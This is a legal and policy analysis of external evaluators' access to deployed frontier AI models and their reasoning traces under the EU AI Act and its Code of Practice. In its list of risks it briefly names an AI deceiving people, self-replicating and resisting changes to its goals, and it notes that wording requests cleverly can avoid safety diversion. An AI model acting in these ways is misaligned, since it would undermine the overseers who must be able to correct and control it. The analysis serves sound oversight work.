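# Access for external evaluators to deployed frontier AI models and their reasoning traces

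## Background on the European rules for the most advanced AI models

The European Union regulates the companies that build the most advanced AI models through Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act, and through a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply with it. Part of the code covers who outside the company can check what a model can do once it is on sale, and with what access. Customers can test the version the company sells, but its safeguards are switched on and its reasoning is often hidden. Anyone who wants more access needs either the company's consent or a law that requires the company to grant it. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still pressing Meta, the last holdout among the major US developers, to agree to a federal review of its AI.

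The European Commission, the EU's executive, can request access to a model and evaluate it. Separately, companies that sign the Safety and Security Chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) promise to give independent external evaluators free access to their models. The value of this promise, the access duty, depends on which models the rules cover and how the Code relates to the AI Act.

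### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose AI model can handle a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, put the lower limit for such models at 10^23 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps computers carry out in training. Every provider of such a model must document it and have a copyright policy. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have heavier duties.

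The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to such capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve.

The AI Act uses training computation as a proxy for a model's capability, which is hard to measure from outside. Under Article 51, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in under twelve days. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning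 that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, even if the model was trained with less computation.

The proxy has become less reliable, as the people who drafted the Code expected. In a statement that Zacherl (2025) published with the full text in *Code of Practice*, the nine experts who led work on the safety chapter wrote that they had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to raise or supplement it. The Commission has the power to do so, but the amendments that the Union adopted in July 2026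 left the threshold unchanged.

The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The rules can therefore cover a model behind a free chatbot, or one supplied by a company with no office in Europe. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

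### What evaluators test

The Code's glossary defines a model evaluation only as a technique for assessing systemic risk, but Measure 3.2 gives more detail. Evaluators examine what a model can do (its capabilities), what it tends to do (its propensities), what its tools and surroundings allow it to do (its affordances) and what effects follow. The methods include sets of questions with known answers, red-teaming (in which testers attack the model's safeguards) and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. The Code also calls for open-ended testing, because a fixed set of questions cannot reveal an ability that nobody thought to ask about.

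A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out the full range of what a model can do, for instance by giving it better tools or more computing time. The need for elicitation is one reason the form of access matters so much to an evaluator.

One model also exists in many versions, with different tuning, tools and safeguards, and evaluators may learn little about one version by testing another. A helpful-only version is one that its developer has trained to follow instructions without training it to refuse harmful ones. Evaluators want this version because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task.

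A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer; the Code's term is "chain-of-thought". Companies often hide it from users, though it can give an evaluator clues to how the model reached its answer.

### From the Act to the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act imposes four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. None of these duties requires a provider to give outside evaluators access to its model, and a provider reading Article 55 alone could conclude that its own staff may do all the testing.

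The Code fills that gap by turning the four duties into ten commitments. It divides most of these into numbered measures and adds further requirements in appendices. A company that has signed the Code (a "signatory") must identify the systemic risks of its model, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. The company explains that decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

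Independent external evaluators, who must not depend on the company for money, operations or management, have a role at two points in this process. Appendix 3.5 requires them to take part in the full risk assessment that the company carries out before release and repeats after major changes. This is pre-market external evaluation, although repeat assessments can happen after release. Measure 3.5 requires the company to give them access as part of post-market monitoring, which lasts from a model's release until its withdrawal from supply.

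Companies do most of the remaining work themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter on this problem from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argued that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the Union to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about evaluation results.

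The Code has limited legal force. Article 55(2) lets a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. CSET told its readers in July 2025 that following the Code creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start by assuming the provider complies, but the Act grants this presumption only for harmonised standards. CSET also expected the Commission to adopt the Code through an implementing act, a binding decision that puts a law into effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of July 2026, deleted the Commission's power to approve codes in that way. According to recital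 41 of the official text on EUR-Lex, codes of practice do not strictly need such approval because they have "limited legal effect" and carry no presumption of conformity.

Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one has been deleted from the Act. The likely reading, based on Recital 41, is that providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2), a rule on authorised representatives, but this must be an error for Article 55(2).) The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have both confirmed that the Code is adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

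A company that signs the Code gets a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but not immunity. The Code's objectives include the caveat that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Failure to adhere is probably not conclusive evidence of a violation either. A signatory that shut evaluators out would break its promise and weaken its main evidence of compliance, but the Commission would still have to show that the failure breached a duty in the Act.

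### Who has signed

The code of practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. The Commission's list, which it updates as it confirms signatures, names 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) that xAI chose only that chapter. xAI still took on the same duty to give outside testers access as companies that signed the whole code.

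The number of companies on the general list of signatories is a poor guide to how many must give evaluators access. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the safety chapter is optional for a provider that neither develops nor plans a model with systemic risk, so a company on the list may not have accepted that chapter. The evidence is better for the largest developers. Anthropic announced that it intended to sign and presented the Code's risk frameworks as an extension of its own Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI explained how its safety and security work follows the Code just before enforcement began, as Daws reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026). The European Commission states in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing the Code.

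Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Euronews reported the company's complaint that the Code holds back innovation and that Europe has taken "the wrong path on AI". Meta is still missing from the Commission's list of signatories, as are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Act applies equally to signatories and non-signatories that supply a model with systemic risk in the Union, but Measure 3.5 applies only to signatories. A non-signatory has to persuade the Commission that its alternative is adequate, and Article 55 leaves open whether an alternative without any outside testing could be. CSET expected the Code to signal the depth and rigour that the authorities would look for in these cases. That prediction seems right, but such a signal gives an evaluator whom Meta turns away nothing to invoke.

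### The four risks that every signatory must assess

Signatories have to search for systemic risks of many kinds, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. Whatever they find, Appendix 1.4 obliges them to assess four:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: the model helps someone to cause an attack or accident with such materials, for instance by making a weapon much easier to design or acquire.
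- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception by the model, self-replication and resistance to changes in its goals.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

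For these four risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers do not suit them.

The Code applies the access duty to each systemic risk separately. Evaluators should receive the model version that is most capable with regard to the risk in question. The exception, which lifts the duty for a model considered similarly safe or safer than one already accepted, also applies to each risk separately. If a new model is much better than its predecessor at breaking into computer networks but no more persuasive, its developer might have to give access to evaluators who study cyber offence while claiming the exception for harmful manipulation. The duty covers every systemic risk that the company identifies, so if it added a fifth risk to its list,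 it would have to give access for that risk too.

### When the rules took effect

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and the duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office could not compel companies. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them, which it still regards as its first choice. The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including fines and access to models for its own evaluations (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, they covered independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

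Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This later deadline applies to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Code's drafters named in July 2025 as typical of the models it covers.

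## What the post-market monitoring duty requires

The access duty is one paragraph of Measure 3.5, which covers how companies should monitor their models after release. Companies can choose most of their monitoring methods under the Code. The paragraph on evaluators is stricter, but much of it depends on the word "adequate", which the Code does not define.

### What monitoring is for

According to the copy of the Code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories monitor a released model mainly to gather information on whether a systemic risk could now be unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. They must also use "best efforts" to gather information for their forecasts of when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached.

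If monitoring leads a company to find a risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report once the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The measure's examples include a serious incident, new capabilities from further training, and signs that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

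Outside evaluators can supply such grounds. Suppose a company released a model after concluding that the model could not carry out a multi-stage attack on a corporate network, and an evaluator with better tools then got it to do so. The company would have good reason to think its assessment was wrong. It would have to do a new full risk assessment, reusing only the parts that still held, and Appendix 3.5 would normally require external evaluators to take part. However, the company judges whether the grounds are reasonable, and it has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update. A company's most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, so a finding that did not prompt an immediate update may still count in the next regular one.

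### Which methods are only examples

The developer must gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. If it builds the model into its own products, such as a chatbot, it must monitor the model there too.

Measure 3.5 then lists eleven methods. Several collect reports from outside through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws), public leaderboards and regular talks with the people a model affects. Others track how people use the model, for instance by searching software repositories, known malware and public forums, by logging inputs and outputs in ways that preserve privacy, or by recording breaches of the terms of use. The list also includes supporting scientific study by academics and independent researchers. The last method is monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as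 hidden reasoning traces.

All eleven methods are examples that the company only has to "take into account", so it may consider a bug bounty and decide against one. But its monitoring as a whole must be "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company that rejected every method on the list would therefore need another way to get the same information.

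Two of the examples resemble the access duty but are separate from it. A company that supports scientific study by funding university research on its model must still give evaluators access. The example about hidden reasoning traces concerns the company's own monitoring. The result is a little odd, because a signatory must let outside evaluators see the traces of its most capable version, but Measure 3.5 does not strictly require the signatory's own staff to read them.

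### What evaluators must receive

The paragraph on evaluators stands apart from the list of examples, and its wording is that signatories "will provide" access. A company therefore cannot replace access with a bug bounty or better logging. For each systemic risk, an adequate number of independent external evaluators must get adequate free access to:

- the version or versions on the market that are most capable with regard to that risk;
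- the reasoning traces of those versions, if available;
- the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards against that risk, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, and their reasoning traces as available.

The company must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications from evaluators. It may set different numbers of evaluators, criteria and security measures for each item. For example, it could give thirty groups access to the version on the market and only three access to the helpful-only version. Small and medium-sized companies have the same duty, though they may ask the AI Office for support. The only exception to the duty, for companies of any size, is for similarly safe or safer models.

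### How much the qualifiers leave to the company

An "adequate number" of evaluators can hardly be zero, and the plural suggests more than one. Beyond that, the number should depend on which risks need testing. Three biosecurity laboratories would not be enough if nobody had access to test the model for cyber offence, though one organisation might cover several risks if it had the expertise. A company can reject applicants, but a lack of qualified applicants is a poor defence if its criteria are so strict that nobody qualifies, because the criteria also have to be suitable.

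The word "adequate" also applies to the access, but Measure 3.5 sets no minimum for the number of queries, the speed or the duration of access, and no deadline for answering an application. According to a recital, every measure should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. On that basis, access is adequate if an evaluator can use it to learn something reliable about the risk. An account that stops working after a few dozen questions would be inadequate for most of the risks the Code covers.

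It's harder to say whether adequate access includes a model's internals. Appendix 3.4 lists what evaluation teams should receive for a full risk assessment, including, as appropriate, the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a text) and its logits (the raw scores from which it picks each next word). An evaluator could argue that "adequate" should mean the same thing in Measure 3.5 as it does in Appendix 3.4. The company could reply that Appendix 3 governs only the full risk assessment, and that Measure 3.5 has its own, shorter list. The company probably has the better argument, except where a risk cannot be studied from the model's outputs alone.

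"Free" could mean that the company charges no entry fee, or that it also covers the cost of running the model. Suppose an evaluator gives a model fifty hacking tasks and a hundred attempts at each, and each attempt uses two million tokens (the fragments of text that companies bill by). At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the bill would be $100,000, which few universities could pay for a single test.

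When a model runs on the company's own computers, "free" is better read as covering the cost of computation. Companies that sell access through an API, the interface by which other software uses a model, usually charge by the token, so the price of access is largely the price of computation. An evaluator who paid the normal rate would not have free access in the ordinary sense. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), written by independent experts, supports this reading because it required companies to give assessors "free research API credits", which cover charges for use. The amount of free access need only be adequate, so a company can still cap it.

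"Free" probably does not cover the evaluator's own costs, such as salaries, test design and the computers that run the test environment. Appendix 3.4 requires adequate compute budgets and engineering support for evaluation teams in the full risk assessment, which shows that the text names such resources when companies must supply them. Measure 3.5 also allows a company to give access by publishing the model's parameters for anyone to download. Evaluators then pay no fee, but they have to find a machine powerful enough to run the model. The only extra expense the measure mentions is transport, which is included when access is on the company's premises.

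The more sensible reading of "if available" is that traces are available when the model produces them and the company can retrieve them. A company might instead read the phrase as "if users can see them", but that would make the clause on reasoning traces pointless, since evaluators with access to the version on the market already see whatever users see. The drafters also knew that companies hide traces, because they gave hidden traces as an example of something to monitor. This wording still lets a company design a model that reasons without writing anything down, and so have no traces to hand over. Measure 7.5 gives a chain-of-thought that is harder for humans to read as an example of what the Model Report should tell the AI Office, but Measure 3.5 does not oblige a company to keep its model's reasoning readable.

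"As appropriate" applies only to the form of access, which can be through an API, on the company's premises, on hardware that the company provides, or by download. It does not let the company decide whether to grant access. The glossary's definition of "appropriate" also limits the choice of form. If a test needs weeks of automated runs, a two-day visit to the company's office would not be suitable for the purpose.

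### How the duty differs from pre-market external evaluation

A company may well invite the same organisations under Measure 3.5 and Appendix 3.5, but the two duties differ in what they demand.

| | Access duty (Measure 3.5) | Pre-market external evaluation (Appendix 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | From release until the company withdraws the model from supply | Before release, and again at each later full risk assessment |
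| Purpose | To help find out whether a risk has become unacceptable or the Model Report needs an update | To inform the company's decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
| Who chooses the evaluators | The company, under criteria that it publishes for applicants | The company, which explains its choice in the Model Report |
| Resources owed | Adequate free access | Adequate access, information, time, computing budget and engineering support |
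| Exceptions | Similarly safe or safer model | Similarly safe or safer model, or a failed search for qualified evaluators |

Appendix 3.5 requires the company to ensure that evaluators carry out evaluations, while Measure 3.5 only requires it to give them the opportunity. This explains much of the difference in the resources evaluators receive. A company that needs an evaluation by a certain date has to give the evaluators what they need to finish it, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Evaluators who apply after release can choose their own questions and may have longer to answer them, but they have to fund most of the work.

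A failed search excuses a company only from pre-market external evaluation. To use this excuse, the company must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 3.5 contains no such excuse, so a company that found nobody before release would still have to offer access afterwards, when access would matter most because no outsider had yet tested the model. There is also a practical case for the difference, because a search before release can delay a launch, whereas evaluators can join at any time after release.

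The provisions also differ on test data. Before release, a company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission. After release, it may access, store and analyse the test results, but only to assess and mitigate systemic risk from the model. It still needs permission to train its models on the inputs or outputs. The post-release rule lets the company act on a dangerous finding, but evaluators who keep their test questions secret have reason to prefer the stricter pre-release rule.

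The AI Office learns less about the access that evaluators get after release. In the Model Report, the company must describe the access and resources it gave to evaluators under Appendix 3.5 and include their available reports. If no such evaluator took part, it must justify their absence. The Code has no matching rules for evaluators under Measure 3.5, although a company must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, which could include theirs. The company must also keep records of its processes and key decisions, which the AI Office can request. The AI Office will probably have to ask how many evaluators applied for access and how many received it.

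### How the wording changed from draft to draft

Most of the argument over external testing concerned the period before release. The experts published their first draft on 14 November 2024 and their second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The first draft would have committed signatories to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", with the AI Office as one possible tester. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the AI Act did not provide for such audits, an objection that companies continued to make.

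In December, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* pulled back slightly, limiting pre-market external assessment to cases where the company could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. According to the draft, providers considered the market for evaluators too young and feared that external assessment would become a system of prior approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing before release.

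The drafters noted that few people had objected to the measure on testing after release, so they only added detail to it. Companies with closed models would have to give external assessors "secure and non-restrictive access" to deployed models. The draft's proposed indicators of compliance included access within 30 days of a formal request, except in exceptional circumstances, and the reporting of all independent test results in the Model Report. But the measure covered only models as deployed and did not mention helpful-only versions or reasoning traces.

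The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, according to *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), a page from BEUC, Europe's main consumer organisation. Before releasing a model, a company would have to get an outside assessment of every systemic risk it had identified, unless the model derived from a safe one, the model was similarly safe to one already on the market, or the company failed to find assessors despite its best efforts. After release, companies would have to run a research programme with API access to the model as sold and to versions without certain safeguards, "such as helpful-only or base models". (A base model has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant.) The free credits were for people doing non-commercial research on systemic risk. The drafters removed all numerical indicators, including the 30-day target for access, partly because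 companies might have worked to the numbers instead of the purpose.

### What each side wanted and what it got

The third draft satisfied neither side. Twelve digital industry associations called it an encouraging but insufficient step, as Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported, and complained about the amount of reporting. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the safeguards were much weaker than in the first draft but welcomed the changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from external assessment.

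In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft argued that external assessment should be optional both before and after release. It sent the paper to the German economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to Microsoft Deutschland's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024). Microsoft cited recital 114 of the AI Act, which lets providers choose internal or external testing, and argued that there were few expert assessors and no settled way to tell whether their tests were valid. It also asked for less emphasis on access to models' internals and more freedom over monitoring methods.

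Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued the opposite in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement for the think tank Interface. They compared internal testing to letting companies write and grade their own exams. They asked why European law should exempt the most powerful AI models from outside checks if it requires such checks for syringes and boilers. They wanted third-party assessment before release by default, exempting only companies that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, partly so that companies would trust them with sensitive information.

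Microsoft's point about recital 114 is serious, but it is less persuasive against a voluntary code, because a provider that objects to external evaluators need not sign it. The shortage of assessors is a better argument for excusing providers that cannot find one than for making all external assessment optional. The final text includes roughly such an excuse for the period before release.

The final Code adopted the main demand of advocates of outside testing by committing signatories to both external evaluation before release and access after it. Its example of an adequate search for evaluators is a public call open for 20 business days, which matches the four weeks Soder and Oueslati proposed and is twice the minimum in the third draft. But the Code kept the exemption for similarly safe models, which their proposal would have left out. Microsoft had suggested encouraging outside assessment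 before release only where a model posed additional risk, the company lacked the expertise to assess it and qualified assessors were available. The final exceptions include counterparts to the first and last of these conditions, but a company's own expertise no longer exempts it from external evaluation.

The final text expanded evaluators' access after release by adding reasoning traces and specifying the most capable version of the model for each risk. Evaluators can also ask for the version with the fewest safeguards, whereas the third draft offered versions "without certain mitigations". The final text dropped the restriction to non-commercial research, so a specialist testing firm may apply if it meets the company's criteria and is independent of the company.

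Some changes between the third draft and the final Code also favoured companies. The third draft's exception for similarly safe models covered assessment before release but did not appear in the paragraphs setting up the research programme after release, whereas the final Code applies it to both. The final Code drops the third draft's requirement that updated Model Reports include new reports from outside assessors who tested the model after release. Companies also gained the right to analyse evaluators' results for safety purposes without asking permission first.

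The rules on a company's own monitoring moved closer to what Microsoft had wanted. The third draft required companies to collect information on breaches of their terms of use and, for closed models, on hidden reasoning traces. The final list includes both as examples rather than requirements. Companies must still monitor their models within their own products, so Microsoft did not get everything it asked for.

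It is hard to tell how much of this was due to lobbying. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, describes dedicated workshops between model providers and the working group chairs. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, were reportedly invited. Most of the nearly four hundred approved organisations had no such access. The workshops gave companies a chance to press for exceptions, but they don't show which clauses changed as a result. Unlike the drafts, the final Code has no notes explaining why each measure changed.

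The AI Office's role in choosing testers shrank over the same months. The first draft named it as a possible tester, and the third let companies use assessors it had recognised. In the final Code, companies choose the evaluators both before and after release, and the AI Office has no approved list they must choose from.

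## Which model version evaluators must be given

A company chooses its evaluators and initially decides which version of its model they will test. Measure 3.5 calls for the version that is most capable with regard to the systemic risk and is "made available on the market". To apply this, the company has to distinguish the versions, rank them, and work out which are on the Union market. Anthropic's releases in 2026 show that all of this is open to argument.

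### One model, many versions

In the Code's glossary, which Zacherl published with the full text, the meaning of "model" depends on the context. When a company assesses a risk, the word covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. When a company compares models, the word means a single version. The glossary cites Measure 3.5 as an example because of its exception for similarly safe models. A company that wants to withhold access therefore has to justify it for a particular version. Showing that its filtered chatbot is no more dangerous than last year's would not justify withholding an unfiltered version for security firms.

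It is also unclear where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under these guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the first stage of training, on a huge body of data, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Anything the same developer does to the model afterwards is part of the same lifecycle. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, adds that such work never creates a new model, however much computation it uses. A threshold of one third of the original computation applies only to other companies that modify the model.

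Product names therefore don't reliably show whether two products are the same model. Two products with different names may be versions of one model, and a small increase in version number may follow a new pre-training run. Because the access duty applies to each model, a company with two models on the market must give evaluators access to the best version of each. If the two products are versions of one model, it may have to give access only to the better one.

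### Why the ranking changes with the risk

The company must rank its versions separately for each systemic risk. Suppose it sells a version for programmers that can run commands on a computer and a version for laboratories that can search the literature and design DNA sequences. The programmers' version would probably be more capable at cyber offence and the laboratory version at biology, so evaluators of those two risks should receive different versions. For harmful manipulation, the most capable version might be a consumer chatbot that remembers a great deal about each user.

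A version's rank also depends on the system around it. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) points out that the settings of the wider system strongly influence what it can do. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and correct its mistakes, can enable a model to carry out an attack it could otherwise only describe. A weaker model with good scaffolding may outperform a stronger one without it.

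Inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it runs, can also reverse the order. In an invented example, version A always solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks and never solves the rest, while version B has a 10% chance of solving any task at each attempt. With one attempt per task, A solves 40% and B solves 10% on average. If the attempts are independent, B solves on average 1 − 0.9^k of the tasks within k attempts. It overtakes A at the fifth attempt, with 41%, and reaches 88% after twenty. An attacker who can make twenty attempts and can tell when one has worked should prefer B.

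Measure 3.5 does not specify the conditions for the ranking. It makes more sense for a company to rank its versions by what a capable attacker could get out of them than by how they perform at default settings, although testing at default settings would take less work and be easy to repeat. Under a recital, companies should consider the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. For the full risk assessment, Appendix 3.2 requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the company's risk scenarios. The appendix does not govern access after release, but it would be odd for a company to use a weaker idea of capability when deciding what outsiders may see. If two versions rank closely, the company can give evaluators both, since Measure 3.5 uses the term "version(s)".

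The company should already have much of the evidence for its ranking of model versions, because its Model Report has to describe the versions on the market, how their risks and safeguards differ, and how test scores compare across them. The AI Office can check the ranking against that report. Evaluators see at most a published summary, so they will usually have to take the ranking on trust.

### A version sold only to vetted customers

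Anthropic previewed its model Mythos in April 2026. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, the company considered the model very good at finding security flaws, so it limited access to vetted institutions that were to find and patch flaws before attackers could exploit them. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that the programme, Project Glasswing, covered more than forty organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which could use the model only for defence. Anthropic reported that Mythos successfully exploited flaws on its own 72.4% of the time, while the earlier Opus 4.6 almost never did. Mythos was an obvious candidate for outside testing on cyber offence, but ordinary customers could not get it.

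A company in this position might say that a version is not on the market until the public can buy it, and that its partners were only trying out a preview. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

The Act's definition of making a model available, in Article 3(10) on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, supports the opposite view. It requires commercial supply but sets no minimum number of customers. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, but free supply can still be commercial. The Code lists limiting access to vetted users as a safety measure, and Measure 4.2 mentions usage restrictions as a way to limit a model's availability on the market. Both provisions are consistent with a model being on the market while access to it is restricted.

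The prototyping argument is also weak, because the partners were using Mythos on real software. Techzine reports that they found more than 10,000 critical flaws in one month, and that Microsoft made the model part of its process for developing secure software. Therefore, a version that vetted customers use for their own work is on the market.

A model must also be on the Union market for Measure 3.5 to cover it. Most of the partners that Techzine names are American companies. *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*, a Lithuanian report in Kauno diena, mentions that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has access outside the United States, but the United Kingdom is not in the Union. Measure 3.5 did not cover the April preview if no partner could use it in a member state, but it probably did if Anthropic supplied the preview for use in places such as Microsoft's European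 offices.

Government restrictions on access can change which version evaluators must be given, even if the model stays the same. Business Standard reports that the White House restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, another powerful Anthropic model, before easing the restrictions. If a government cuts off all supply to the Union, a weaker version may become the most capable one on the Union market until supply resumes.

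### A public version that passes some requests to a weaker model

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It belonged to the same class as Mythos, but its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An evaluator who tests such a product through the ordinary interface is testing a mixture of the two models. Suppose the strong model solves 80% of a set of hacking tasks and the weak one 20%, and the safeguards divert three quarters of the tasks at random. The evaluator would measure 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%, which is neither model's success rate. An attacker who learned to word requests to avoid diversion would get results closer to 80%.

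The company could argue that the version on the market is the whole product, including the diversion of some requests away from the strong model. Customers can't buy anything else, and under the glossary, a model with different safeguards is a different version. An evaluator could reply that "most capable" refers to ability, which diversion hides but doesn't reduce, so evaluators should get the strong model's answer to every request.

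The company has the better argument about which version Measure 3.5 describes as being on the market. Winning that argument helps it little, because evaluators must also receive the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards against the risk, and Measure 3.5 does not require that version to be on the market. Diverting requests for safety reasons is a safeguard, much like the Code's examples of filtering a model's inputs and training it to refuse. Evaluators should therefore be able to reach the strong model without diversion, perhaps through a helpful-only version.

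If a company diverted easy requests to a cheaper model to save money, the rule on fewest safeguards would not remove the diversion, because it is not a safety measure. To avoid it, evaluators would have to show that the company also sells a version in which the strong model always answers, for instance in a more expensive subscription.

If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from the same pre-training run, they are probably two versions of one model. Mythos 5 would then be the obvious version to give evaluators of cyber offence, as long as some customers could use it in the Union. If none could, evaluators could still ask for Fable 5 without the diversion, which might be much the same as Mythos 5.

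### A stronger version used only inside the company

Companies often use a model themselves before they sell it. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Some internal models help build their successors, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

Pistillo sets out a case that the AI Act covers such models, but treats the question as open. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". When a provider builds its own model into such a system, the model counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* reproduces. A model generally can't do useful work unless it is part of a system that gives it tools and permissions. On this argument, the model would count as placed on the market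 once the company put that system into service for its own staff.

Recital 97 also exempts models used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". An evaluator could read this as cancelling the exemption for these models. A company could answer that an obligation is "relevant" only once the conditions for that obligation are met.

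The strongest exclusion in the Act covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research to develop a product or improve its manufacture. Using a model to help build the next commercial model looks more like product research, so the exclusion would probably not apply. Geography is a bigger obstacle to the argument from "own use", because a company whose staff use the model only in California is not using it in the EU. Pistillo also considers whether the Act could apply through systems whose output is used in the EU.

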